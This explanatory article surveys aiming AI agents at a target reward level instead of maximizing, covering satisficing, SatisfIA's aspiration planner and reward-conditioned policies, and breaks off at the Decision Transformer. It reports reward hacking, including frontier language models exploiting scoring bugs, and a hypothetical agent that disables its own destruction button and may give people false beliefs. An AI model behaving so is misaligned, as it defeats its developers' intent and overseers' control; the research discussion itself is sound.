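# Training agents to aim at a target level instead of maximizing reward

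## What it means to aim at a level of reward

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent acts, a scoring rule turns the results into numbers, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. Developers nearly always train the agent to get the highest score it can. In a smaller line of research, the agent instead aims for a set level on each task, usually an estimate of what that task allows, and gains nothing by exceeding it. Researchers are interested in this approach mostly because the score rarely matches what the developer wants, and an agent that tries hard to raise it can do things the developer never intended.

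### A small task

Suppose a robot works in an orchard for two rounds. In each round it has three options. It can pick the low branches by hand, which always yields 4 apples. It can shake a tree, which brings down 12 apples half the time and none the other half. Or it can stand idle.

The *reward* is the number the robot receives after each round, here the count of apples that land in the basket. An *episode* is one full run of the task, and the *return* is the total reward over the episode:

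$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T .$$

A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the robot chooses. "Shake both times" is a policy, and so is "pick by hand, then toss a coin to decide whether to go on". Because the trees are unpredictable, the same policy can give different returns in different episodes. We therefore usually compare policies by their *expected return*, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$, the average return over many episodes. Picking by hand twice always gives 8 apples, so its expected return is 8. Shaking twice gives no apples in a quarter of episodes, 12 in half and 24 in the remaining quarter, so its expected return is 12.

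In practice, the policy is usually a trained neural network. For a language model, an episode is often a single answer to a single prompt, with one reward at the end. An *instance* is a particular task, prompt or episode that the agent faces.

### The reward is usually a stand-in

The orchard's owner wants undamaged fruit this year and healthy trees next year. The basket count is a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for what the designer wants, but it does not measure bruises or broken branches. Shaking the trees scores higher than picking the fruit, so a robot that learns from the count learns to shake. This is *proxy exploitation*, which means raising the proxy in ways that do not help what the designer wants, or that harm it. Much of the literature calls it reward hacking.

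The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a flaw in the proxy from its exploitation. Let $r^*(x,y)$ be the true objective and $\tilde r(x,y)$ the proxy, where $x$ is the situation and $y$ is what the agent does. The proxy has a flaw whenever it fails to rank outputs as $r^*$ does. Exploitation begins when training systematically moves the agent toward outputs that raise $\tilde r$ and lower $r^*$. A flaw can exist long before training exploits it. According to Wang and colleagues, a high proxy score tends to go with real quality early in training. Strong optimization then pushes the policy toward unusual outputs, which the evaluator had few examples of, and the proxy score stops tracking quality there.

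OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the racing. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

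The boat agent had no notion of what a race is, so it could not have known better. Ignorance does not explain the more recent cases. The language models in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) exploited bugs in scoring code, although on many tasks they could state, when asked, that users would not want this. (METR is an organization that evaluates AI models.)

No simple program can check whether an answer is helpful, so developers of language models build a proxy out of human judgments. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to score the preferred answer $y_w$ above the rejected one $y_l$. In the standard version, the difference between the two scores sets the predicted probability that people prefer $y_w$:

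$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))}} .$$

The language model then trains against these scores, which are far from reliable. *HARVE* (2026), a paper on making reward models harder to fool, tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one altered to exploit the scorer. Depending on the model, the good answer scored higher in 68 to 84 percent of pairs on average, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. When the altered answer had its hedges removed, one model got only 21 percent of pairs right.

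Training of this kind usually includes a *KL penalty*. The developer keeps a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training, and charges the new policy for moving away from it:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The second term measures how much more likely the new policy makes its own answers than the reference policy did, averaged on a logarithmic scale, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this drift is penalized. The policy still maximizes, but it stops moving when the penalty for drifting further would outweigh the extra reward.

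### Satisficing

The idea of stopping at "good enough" predates these systems. In the 1950s the American social scientist Herbert Simon criticized the standard economic assumption that people know every option, can work out all the consequences and pick the best. He saw no evidence that people do, or could do, such calculations when a choice is at all complex.

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) gives the example of someone selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller takes the first offer of at least $15,000. Although $25,000 is better than $16,000, Simon pointed out that the seller may never have both offers to choose between. The method also saves a great deal of work. Simon tried it on two middle-game chess positions, looking for a clearly good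 line of play instead of the best one. Sixteen moves allow about $10^{24}$ legal variations, and Simon needed to examine fewer than 100.

The boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory is the *aspiration level*, a term Simon took from psychology. The level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Repeated failure therefore lowers it until some option meets it and the search ends. In an appendix, Simon worked out the best acceptance price for each day, which equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing today and pricing optimally from tomorrow on. The seller would need almost complete information about future offers to compute that price. An ordinary seller instead starts high and adjusts as offers come in.

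Simon named this way of choosing *satisficing*. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he acknowledged that satisficing with a level that adapts might match optimal choice in the long run, once search costs are counted.

Simon's reason for stopping was that looking further takes time and effort. The seller has no doubt that more money is better. Researchers who want AI agents to stop at a level mostly worry instead that the score may be wrong and that a higher score may mean a worse outcome. Faster computers weaken Simon's reason but may make this worry more pressing, since a faster search also finds more ways to exploit errors in the score.

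"At least a given level" is ambiguous when outcomes are uncertain. Simon (1953), in a draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, listed three readings for a level $k$: every possible outcome gives at least $k$, the expected pay-off is at least $k$, or the probability of ending up below $k$ stays under some small bound. In the orchard, if $k$ is 6 apples, picking by hand twice satisfies all three. Shaking twice satisfies the second but not the first, and it satisfies the third only if the owner tolerates a one-in-four chance of an empty basket. The definitions below use the expected pay-off.

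### Three agents in one orchard

Suppose the owner sends out three robots, and gives two of them the level $N = 6$.

| Agent | Goal when told to pick apples | Formula | Policies that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | As many as it can | $\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} J(\pi')$ | Shake twice (12) |
| Satisficer | At least $N$ in expectation | $J(\pi) \ge N$ | By hand twice (8); one round of each (10); shake twice (12); others |
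| Aspiring agent | $N$ in expectation, neither below nor above | $J(\pi) = N$ | By hand once, then a coin toss on whether to repeat it (6); shake once, then idle (6); others |

The maximizer's policy also satisfies the satisficer's formula, because the formula sets a minimum reward but no maximum. A satisficer may therefore shake both trees. The aspiring agent has a maximum as well as a minimum, which rules out shaking both trees when $N = 6$.

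The formula fixes the average total but not how the robot reaches it, so it does not rule out shaking. The coin-tossing policy and the policy of shaking once both average 6 apples, but only one of them is safe for the trees. The formula also puts little constraint on any single day's total, so the coin-tossing robot can meet the target even though it brings home either 4 or 8 apples each day and never 6.

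An exact number is often stricter than anyone needs, and an interval $N^- \le J(\pi) \le N^+$ works the same way. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) define an aspiration as a set of acceptable expected totals on several measures at once. One example is buying ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges in any mixture, for at most one euro each. They do not assume that more is always better on any of the measures.

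### Why the level depends on the instance

In the small orchard, the lowest expected return is 0, which the robot gets by standing idle, and the highest is 12. The range between them is the *feasibility interval*. The robot can achieve any expected return in this interval by making some of its choices randomly, as with the coin toss. Dima and colleagues use a more general form of this fact, for finite tasks in which the agent never visits the same state twice.

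If the target is 20 apples, no policy reaches it on average, although a robot that shakes twice will sometimes bring home 24. The satisficer finds no acceptable policy, and the aspiring agent's equation has no solution. If the aspiring agent is built to come as close as it can, it shakes both times, as the maximizer does, so a target that is too high leads to the behavior it was meant to prevent.

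If the robot moves to a larger orchard with the same yields and ten rounds, the interval runs from 0 to 60. Picking by hand for five rounds gives 20 apples with no risk, and the robot then stops, leaving two thirds of the attainable return uncollected. A target of 20 is therefore impossible in the first orchard but easy in the second. A target of half the attainable return makes sense in both (6 apples and 30), but someone has to know or estimate what is attainable.

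Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, examined what a satisficer does when its level is out of reach. Their agent chooses again and again among options that each pay 1 or 0 with an unknown probability. It values option $i$ at

$$I_i = \rho_i\,(\bar r_i - S),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the share of past tries that went to the option, $\bar r_i$ is its average pay-off so far and $S$ is the level. The agent takes the option with the highest value. Suppose there are two options, which pay off 70 and 50 percent of the time. With $S = 0.6$, the better one has a positive value once the averages are accurate, and the agent stays with it. With $S = 1$ both values are negative, and each further try makes the chosen option look worse by raising its share. The agent then switches to the other. The shares settle where the shortfalls balance, at $0.3\rho_1 =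 0.5\rho_2$, so the agent goes on giving 37.5 percent of its tries to the worse option for as long as it runs.

The simulations of Shinriki and colleagues show this on a larger scale, with eight options and 1,000 runs. With the level fixed at 1, the loss relative to always choosing the best option grew linearly. The loss was smaller when the agent lowered its level toward the best average it had seen so far, keeping a margin that shrank as evidence against the other options built up. This method implements Simon's falling aspiration level. Because the tests measure loss against always choosing the best option, they show that an unattainable level is wasteful but cannot show whether stopping early is wise. The simulations also included a level halfway between the best option and the second best. Only the best option can meet that level, so satisficing then amounts to maximizing.

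The case for separate levels is even stronger with language models. A reward model learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all its scores on one prompt would not change its predictions. A score of 2 may therefore mark an excellent answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another, and a single target score for all prompts has no fixed meaning.

### Where the views part

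Researchers broadly agree that proxies have flaws and that strong optimization finds them. They respond in four ways.

- Replace maximization with targets. The agent trains or plans toward a level for each instance, as in the planner of Dima and colleagues, which passes an aspiration along from step to step.
- Give the agent its target as an input. A reward-conditioned policy, such as the Decision Transformer, learns to act as past episodes with a given return did, so that a user can request one return today and another tomorrow.
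- Maximize within limits. The KL penalty belongs here, and so does the quantilizer, which acts at random from the top few percent of some base distribution of actions, in order of expected return.
- Maximize, and put the effort into repairing the reward.

The disagreement is about five questions. Does a target reduce the exploitation of a flawed reward? How can anyone estimate the right target for each task, including unsolved ones? Can a trained agent reach the level that a user requests? Does an agent with a modest target use modest means, or does it take one drastic action to reach the target and then do nothing? How much does an agent lose by stopping at the target, especially when the reward is sound?

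## The case for replacing maximization with a target

The planner of Dima and colleagues came out of SatisfIA, a project that the mathematician Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. According to the project's page, about 15 part-time volunteers design agents that do not maximize an objective and test them in small simulated worlds. In 2024 the group published its reasoning in a series of five posts, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, which opens with an *Informal introduction* by Jacobs (2024).

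### Why no objective function may be safe to maximize

The argument starts from the concerns that very capable general-purpose AI may be inevitable and that there may be no objective function it could safely maximize. SatisfIA gives four reasons for the second. There may be no universal moral truths for a function to capture. People have long tried and failed to agree on values, so they may not manage it in time. Even a good function might be very hard to write in a form a computer can evaluate. And if someone managed to, the result might be so complicated that nobody could check whether the agent follows it.

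Using targets doesn't solve all of these problems. Somebody still has to decide what to measure and which levels are acceptable, and a learned agent might ignore a target as it might an objective. The project is a bet that a mistake does less damage in a constraint than in an objective. A maximizer whose objective includes only temperature will give up anything else for a slightly better temperature. An agent that only has to keep temperature within a range can usually do so in many ways, some of which may be harmless.

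In the project's example, a powerful AI system that manages the climate should keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, rather than maximize some complicated function of the two. The agent tracks what SatisfIA calls an *evaluation metric*, a quantity that, unlike a satisficer's score, need not be good or bad in itself. One example is a patient's body mass, because both too much and too little are unhealthy.

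SatisfIA defines a maximizer as an agent whose decision algorithm takes an objective function and searches for the action with the highest expected value. This answers a common objection that the distinction between maximizing and aiming at a target is empty, because we can always construct a function that scores an agent's actual choices highest. Under SatisfIA's definition, a function constructed afterwards to fit the behavior doesn't make the agent a maximizer. However, an agent can still do extreme things without searching for a maximum.

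### The working hypotheses

The SatisfIA project asks readers to accept several hypotheses for the sake of argument. The central one is that no powerful agent should maximize any function of the state or history of the world. The project would still allow some optimization inside the agent, such as making its choices as random as its constraints permit, because randomness is a property of the policy and not of the world.

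Another hypothesis is that programmers must write the agent's decision rule by hand, because a rule that emerges from training might turn out to be a maximizer. A world model, which can be trained, predicts what each action would lead to, and a fixed algorithm picks an action from those predictions. People can read an algorithm they wrote, and they may be able to prove things about it.

The remaining hypotheses concern method. The researchers first assume that the agent has a good world model and postpone the problems of learning one. Heitzig and a colleague had started with learning agents, in work on aspiration-based Q-learning, but ran into difficulties that had more to do with the learning algorithms than with targets. The researchers also assume that some safety criteria, such as how much an action changes the surroundings, apply almost everywhere and need no theory of human values.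 Finally, the agent should compute everything step by step, because the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

### The basic algorithm

The world model lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Each transition changes the metric by an expected amount $\delta(s,a,s')$, and the return is the sum of these changes over an episode. The user sets a target $E(s_0)$ for the starting state, and the agent has to make its expected return equal to that target rather than maximize it.

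Before acting, the agent works out what is possible. It starts at the end of the episode, where nothing more can happen and the future return is 0, and works backwards:

$$\overline Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[\delta(s,a,s')+\overline V(s')\big],\qquad \overline V(s)=\max_a \overline Q(s,a).$$

These are the highest expected returns the agent can still get after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and from state $s$ in general. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lowest expected returns, $\underline Q$ and $\underline V$. Each state $s$ then has a feasibility interval $[\underline V(s),\overline V(s)]$, and each action $a$ in that state has the interval $[\underline Q(s,a),\overline Q(s,a)]$.

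The agent then repeats four steps until the episode ends.

1. **Clip.** For each action, it moves the current target $E(s)$ to the nearest point in that action's interval. The result is the action's own target, $E(s,a)$.
2. **Pick two candidates.** One action, $a^-$, has a target no higher than $E(s)$. The other, $a^+$, has a target no lower than $E(s)$. They can be the same action.
3. **Mix.** It takes $a^+$ with the probability $p$ that makes the two targets average out to $E(s)$, and $a^-$ otherwise:
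$$p=\frac{E(s)-E(s,a^-)}{E(s,a^+)-E(s,a^-)}.$$
If both targets already equal $E(s)$, any probability will do.
4. **Rescale.** After seeing the new state $s'$, it places the new target at the same relative height in the interval of $s'$ as the old one had in the interval of the action. A target a quarter of the way up stays a quarter of the way up.

The last step never subtracts what the agent has already collected, but if no chance is involved, rescaling has the same effect. This is because an action's interval includes the change that the action is about to cause, while the next state's interval does not. For example, an agent that wants 14 apples and picks 6 has a target of 8 the next day.

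### Shopping for apples

The project illustrates the algorithm with a household robot that goes out for apples about once a week. The household eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep 5 in reserve, so with $x$ apples in stock it sets the target at $26-x$. Hitting the target on average is good enough here, because a shortfall one week raises the target the next.

The worked example uses smaller numbers. The robot can walk to the market, take public transport, or stay at home. Walking always gets it there before closing time, while public transport does so in two cases out of three and otherwise brings it home with nothing. At the market, it buys one or two packs of three apples. The expected number of apples therefore lies in $[3,6]$ for walking, $[2,4]$ for public transport, and $[0,0]$ for staying at home. Across all three options, the interval is $[0,6]$.

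Suppose the target is 2.5 apples. Clipping gives walking a target of 3, public transport 2.5 and staying at home 0. The robot's next step depends on which candidates it picks.

If the agent randomizes between staying at home and walking, it walks with probability $2.5/3=5/6$. At the market its target is 3, the bottom of the interval, so it buys one pack. The average is $5/6\times 3=2.5$.

If the robot picks staying at home and public transport, public transport matches the target of 2.5 exactly, so the robot takes it for certain. This target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. At the market, the new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, at 3.75, so the robot buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4. It reaches the market only two times in three, so the average is again $2/3\times 3.75=2.5$.

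The target rises from 2.5 to 3.75 in the second case because the lucky trips have to make up for the unlucky ones. This is a little odd, since a person who wanted two or three apples would not buy extra just because the bus came on time.

### The guarantee

Both routes hit 2.5. The project proves that the expected return always equals the target if the world model predicts the transitions correctly and the first target lies in the feasibility interval of the starting state. This holds whichever candidates the agent picks. The proof covers tasks that have finitely many states and in which the agent never returns to a state it has left.

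The proof works backwards from the end, like the calculation of the intervals. In a final state the only feasible target is 0, and the agent gets 0. Now suppose the claim holds for every state that can follow $s$. To show that it also holds for $s$, we need to check two things.

The first is the rescaling step. Write $\lambda$ for the relative height of the action's target in its interval. By assumption, the agent will on average collect $\underline V(s')+\lambda\,[\overline V(s')-\underline V(s')]$ from each next state $s'$. Adding the immediate change and averaging over the next states gives

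$$\underline Q(s,a)+\lambda\,\big[\overline Q(s,a)-\underline Q(s,a)\big]=E(s,a),$$

because the ends of the action's interval are themselves averages of this kind. The agent therefore meets the target of whichever action it takes.

The second is the mixing step, where the agent chooses $p$ so that the two action targets average to $E(s)$. An agent that meets the action targets therefore also meets the state's target, and the same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the start. Each new target also stays inside the relevant interval, so the agent never faces a target it cannot meet.

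### Why hitting the average is not enough

A much cruder rule has the same guarantee. The agent could toss a weighted coin at the start of the episode, then either maximize or minimize throughout. To average 2.5 apples out of a possible 6, it would maximize with probability 5/12.

| Method | No apples | 3 apples | 6 apples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home or walk | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 2.5 |
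| Public transport | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2.5 |
| Maximize or minimize | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 2.5 |

The crude rule is merely annoying when the task involves apples. The project's more serious example is an agent that must restore the climate to its pre-industrial state, as measured by global mean temperature. Under the crude rule, the agent could choose at random between causing an ice age and runaway warming, with the probabilities set so that the expected temperature is exactly on target. Widening the target to a range would not help, because the expected temperature would still fall inside it.

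The basic algorithm avoids this when the target lies inside the interval of the action the agent takes, because the agent can then continue with a moderate target. If the target lies outside that interval, clipping moves it to one end, and from then on the agent behaves exactly like a maximizer or a minimizer. For example, the robot that walks to the market buys the minimum, although public transport would have let it keep its target of 2.5. The agent must also know how to maximize, because it computes the maximizing policy to find the top of each interval.

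The project suggests building the intervals from two more moderate policies instead. The target could also be rescaled into each action's interval instead of clipped, but that makes the results vary more. Suppose the agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and has a target of one in total. With clipping, it buys exactly one, whereas with rescaling it buys an apple with probability one half each day and ends up with zero or two apples half the time.

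### Targets on several metrics

Another way to exclude the climate lottery is to add conditions to the target. Dima and colleagues show how to do this with a metric that is 1 if the episode ends in a given event and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the event's probability. A user could then set two requirements that the lottery fails: at least a 90 percent chance that warming ends up between zero and two degrees, and at most a tiny chance of an ice age.

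The required probabilities should be looser than the best that any policy can achieve. If a user asks for the highest possible probability of success, only a policy that maximizes this probability will qualify. The user also has to think of the bad events in advance, which is much the same problem as writing a complete objective function.

The geometry is harder with several metrics. The attainable averages form an interval for one metric, a polygon for two, and a many-sided solid for more, which may have a great many corners. Dima and colleagues' planner uses a simpler shape inside this one. For $d$ metrics, its corners are the expected returns of $d+1$ fixed reference policies, so for two metrics it is a triangle. If the target set is attainable at all, suitable reference policies exist, and none of them needs to randomize.

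The steps are then similar to those for apples. The planner picks one candidate freely from all available actions. For each corner of the triangle, it also picks a candidate from the actions that lead in that direction. It slides a copy of the target set into each candidate's triangle, shrinking the copy if it does not fit. It then looks for probabilities that give the free candidate as much weight as possible, using the other candidates to keep the mixture inside the original target set. After each observation, it moves the target set to the corresponding place in the new triangle.

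Shrinking the range has the useful side effect that an agent that starts as a satisficer, with a minimum and no real maximum, can gain a maximum later in the episode. This happens if the shrunken range no longer reaches the top of what is possible. The agent then avoids maximizing in situations where an ordinary satisficer would maximize.

The amount of computation looks manageable. Computation at each step grows in proportion to the number of actions and only polynomially with the number of metrics, $d$. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long the search for reference policies takes, so they measured it on 1,000 random ten-step tasks for each number of metrics from one to eight. The search needed fewer than $2d+1$ attempts on average (fewer than 17 with eight metrics). This result is encouraging about the geometry, but it is limited evidence about realistic settings because the tasks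 had only two actions per step and a known world model.

For longer tasks, the project's post *Outlook* sketches a hierarchy in which a higher level breaks the task into subtasks for a lower level. Dima and colleagues point out that target sets suit such subtasks even when the overall goal is to maximize something.

### Spending the freedom on safety

Maximization usually leaves one acceptable policy, or a few equivalent ones, while a target leaves a great many. Heitzig (2024) explains in *Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals* that an exact target removes only one dimension from the space of policies, and a target range removes none. The algorithm works whichever candidates the agent picks, so designers can choose the rule for picking them with safety in mind.

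The proposal depends heavily on how the agent chooses among the policies that meet the target. The project does not rely on the agent picking one at random, because harmful policies may not be rare enough for that to be safe.

Good criteria for avoiding extreme actions are hard to find. Heitzig tries some simple ones on an agent that has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat at most six a day. One criterion favors actions whose target lies near the middle of their interval. Under it, the agent harvests six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third, then rests. Another criterion favors small daily changes. Under that one, the agent does nothing for four days and then has to harvest two, six and six. Adding the two criteria together still gives six apples on the first day. All of these criteria evaluate only one step ahead, so they don't account for how doing little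 today can make later days harder.

The project therefore turned to criteria that take the whole future into account. One is *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to, or if it malfunctioned. Dima and colleagues compute it backwards, like the intervals:

$$H(s)=\log\sum_a e^{H(s,a)},\qquad H(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[-\log P(s'\mid s,a)+H(s')\big],$$

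with $H=0$ in final states. Roughly, $e^{H}$ counts the different ways in which things could go. In the apple example it is 1 for staying at home, 2 for walking (one pack or two) and 3 for public transport, which may also fail. An agent that prefers low values would tend to choose between staying at home and walking, and that is also the route with the least variable result.

The measure doesn't depend on what the outcomes mean, which fits the hypothesis that safety criteria need no theory of human values. But an action that is certain to end the episode in disaster therefore has a disordering potential of zero, the best possible score, so other criteria are needed for such cases. Dima and colleagues also suggest penalizing departures from a default policy, which could come from watching people do similar tasks. Heitzig mentions the distance between the first and last states.

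Any list of criteria may leave something out, and an agent that strictly minimized the combined penalty would be optimizing a flawed objective again. The proposed remedy is to make low-penalty actions more likely without making them certain:

$$\pi(a)\propto \exp\!\Big(-\beta\sum_j \alpha_j\, g_j(a)\Big).$$

Here $g_j(a)$ is the penalty from criterion $j$, $\alpha_j$ is its weight, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalties count. Dima and colleagues argue that an action chosen at random from the adequate ones is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. This is plausible when most adequate actions are harmless, but less so when many are dangerous.

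### A correct model and a hand-written rule

The guarantee holds only if the agent's world model is correct, and no agent in a complicated environment will have a correct one. In the apple example, suppose the robot believes public transport succeeds two times in three, but it actually succeeds half the time. The robot still aims for 3.75 apples at the market, and its average falls to about 1.9. The robot that chooses between staying at home and walking is unaffected, because it never relied on the estimate for public transport. Errors therefore do more harm on some routes than on others, and the guarantee doesn't show which.

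An error in the agent's model makes it miss its target, whereas a maximizer would seek out the actions that its model overrates. This advantage is real but limited, because the safety criteria depend on the same model and the agent cannot avoid a side effect that it does not foresee. The project's answer is to first find a decision rule that is safe with a good model, since a rule that fails even then is not worth pursuing. Dima and colleagues add that agents could learn the reference policies by trial and error. The criteria that measure unpredictability would still need the transition probabilities, which the agent would have to learn separately.

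The requirement of a hand-written decision rule is more restrictive because it excludes any system in which one large network, trained end to end, chooses the actions. SatisfIA explicitly lists single-transformer designs among those it rules out. Most of today's language-model agents have this design, so the guarantee does not apply to them, even if someone trains them toward targets.

Heitzig defended the requirement again in a 2026 comment, drawing partly on experience with a bot running on the language model Claude Opus 4.6. The bot's instructions told it "to increase (not to maximize!)" people's power to pursue their goals, but it often told people that it was trying to maximize human empowerment. This is one person's account of one bot, and it concerns what the bot wrote more than what it did. Heitzig concedes that better models might not do this, but remains skeptical that anyone can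 verify the safety of a system whose decision-making comes from training.

According to the same comment, systems with hand-written decision rules are fairly easy to build, but they are not yet as useful or impressive as learned ones. Heitzig concludes that researchers should spend more time improving them. A developer choosing a design today could reasonably conclude the opposite, and there is no strong argument against this until someone shows such a system doing valuable work.

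### From targets to human power

The group's recent work keeps the hand-written rule but loosens the ban on objectives. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes that an agent should try to increase people's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have. The agent needs a world model, a wide set of possible goals, and a model of how people would behave if they had those goals, but it does not need to know anyone's actual goals.

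Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version of the measure from a list of desired properties. For person $h$ and possible goal $g$, let $C_h(g)$ be the probability that the person reaches the goal, with a discount for delay. The person's power is

$$I_h=\log_2\sum_g C_h(g)^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta>1,$$

and they suggest $\zeta=2$. Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes for certain has 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has 0 bits, because reliable options count for more.

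The measure for a population is $P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$, which gives most weight to the people with the least power. With $\xi=1$, two people with 2 bits each give $P=1$. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, $P$ falls to about $-0.09$. Another formula combines these values over time and over uncertain futures, again with extra weight on bad cases.

The agent then chooses each action $a$ with probability proportional to $2^{\beta Q(a)}$, where $Q(a)$ is the long-term human power it expects after $a$. An action whose $Q$ is one bit higher is $2^{\beta}$ times as likely to be chosen. Heitzig and Potham keep $\beta$ finite because the model may be wrong, and because their measure will almost certainly miss subtle aspects of power, which full maximization might drive to undesirable states.

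This is the old argument against maximization, but it now supports a softer kind of maximization instead of a target. Human power in this sense is a function of the state of the world, more of it is better, and a larger $\beta$ brings the agent closer to a maximizer. Heitzig and Potham also mention an alternative closer to the earlier program, in which the agent could pursue something else as long as human power does not fall below its starting level. They set it aside in their paper and warn that there may be no policy that satisfies the condition. The design in Heitzig's 2026 comment applies a similar condition by first discarding any action with more than a small probability of reducing human power.

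The predicted behavior is mixed. In one simplified case, a person gives wrong answers 10 percent of the time, and the agent asks for one confirmation before it acts. In another, the agent usually lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive them of its help. Heitzig and Potham also expect that it might give people false beliefs about each other when accurate ones would leave people worse off. They are unsure whether to call such effects undesirable, because the agent produces them only when doing so raises the measure of human power. But they also say the measure is almost certainly incomplete, so a higher score is weak reassurance. The 2026 paper contains proofs and small worked cases, with experiments left to a companion paper.

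## The case for giving the agent its target as an input

SatisfIA's planner needs a hand-written decision rule and a world model to work out what is attainable. In 2019, two research groups proposed a way to build an agent that takes a target and needs neither. They record past episodes, good and bad, along with the return each one reached. They then train a network to predict which action the agent took, given the situation and the return that followed. At test time, a user enters the return they want, and the network picks the kind of action that led to such returns in the past.

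Schmidhuber (2019) called this *upside-down reinforcement learning* in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, because it takes the return as an input, whereas standard methods try to predict it. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) arrived at nearly the same method in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, and the resulting policy is usually called reward-conditioned, as in their title. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) use a similar name in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* for a policy whose input describes the reward function to maximize rather than a level to reach.

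### Every episode is a good example of something

Supervised learning needs correct answers to copy, but in reinforcement learning nobody knows the best action, and the reward only measures how well things went. Kumar and colleagues get around this by treating every recorded action as a correct answer for the return its episode achieved. A mediocre episode, for example, can teach the agent how to get a mediocre return, even though it is a poor example of how to get the highest one.

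Suppose the orchard robot now works three rounds a day, and the record covers three days. The label on each action is the *return-to-go*, the number of apples the robot collected from that round until the end of the day.

| Day | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Label 8: by hand, 4 apples | Label 4: by hand, 4 apples | Label 0: idle |
| Tuesday | Label 16: shake, 12 apples | Label 4: by hand, 4 apples | Label 0: idle |
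| Wednesday | Label 28: shake, 12 apples | Label 16: shake, 12 apples | Label 4: by hand, 4 apples |

In symbols, the label at step $t$ is $\hat G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$. The network $\pi_\theta$ sees the state $s_t$, the label and the number of steps left, $h_t$. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, which means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\text{episodes}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t \mid s_t,\, \hat G_t,\, h_t\big).$$

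This loss penalizes the network only for predicting the wrong action. It does not compare the return a user requests with the return the agent gets, so it is not a target-matching loss. The hope is that a network that predicts the actions well will also reach the requested returns.

The right action for a given target can depend on the number of steps left. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example in which the agent can earn 1 point in one step, or earn 2 points and then lose 1 in the next. Both routes total 1 point, so the correct first action depends on whether the user asked for that total in one step or two.

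If there were few states and a long record, we wouldn't need a network. We could take all past stretches that started in the same state, had the same length and earned the same return, and count how often each action came first. But in most real tasks, few or no past stretches match a request exactly. For example, a request for 20 apples matches nothing in the table. A network can estimate the missing cases if the task is regular enough. Srivastava and colleagues compare this to hitting a ball a few times and inferring that you have to hit it harder to make it go faster.

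### The countdown

At test time, the user makes one request at the start, and a simple program subtracts each new reward from it. Suppose the owner asks for 16 apples in three rounds, and the network has learned the record above.

| Round | Request | Rounds left | Action | Apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3 | Shake | 12 |
| 2 | 16 − 12 = 4 | 2 | By hand | 4 |
| 3 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 1 | Idle | 0 |

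If the owner asks for 8, the same network picks by hand twice and then idles. If the owner asks for 28, it shakes twice and then picks by hand.

The countdown aims at the total for this particular day, while SatisfIA's planner only has to be right on average and does not make up for a bad draw. With the countdown, if the first shake brings down nothing, the request stays at 16 with two rounds left, and the robot shakes again. If the second shake fails too, the robot faces a request for 16 apples in one round, which it cannot meet and has never seen.

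### The Decision Transformer

The best-known version uses the network design behind language models. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, write each episode as a sequence,

$$\hat G_1, s_1, a_1, \hat G_2, s_2, a_2, \dots, \hat G_T, s_T, a_T,$$

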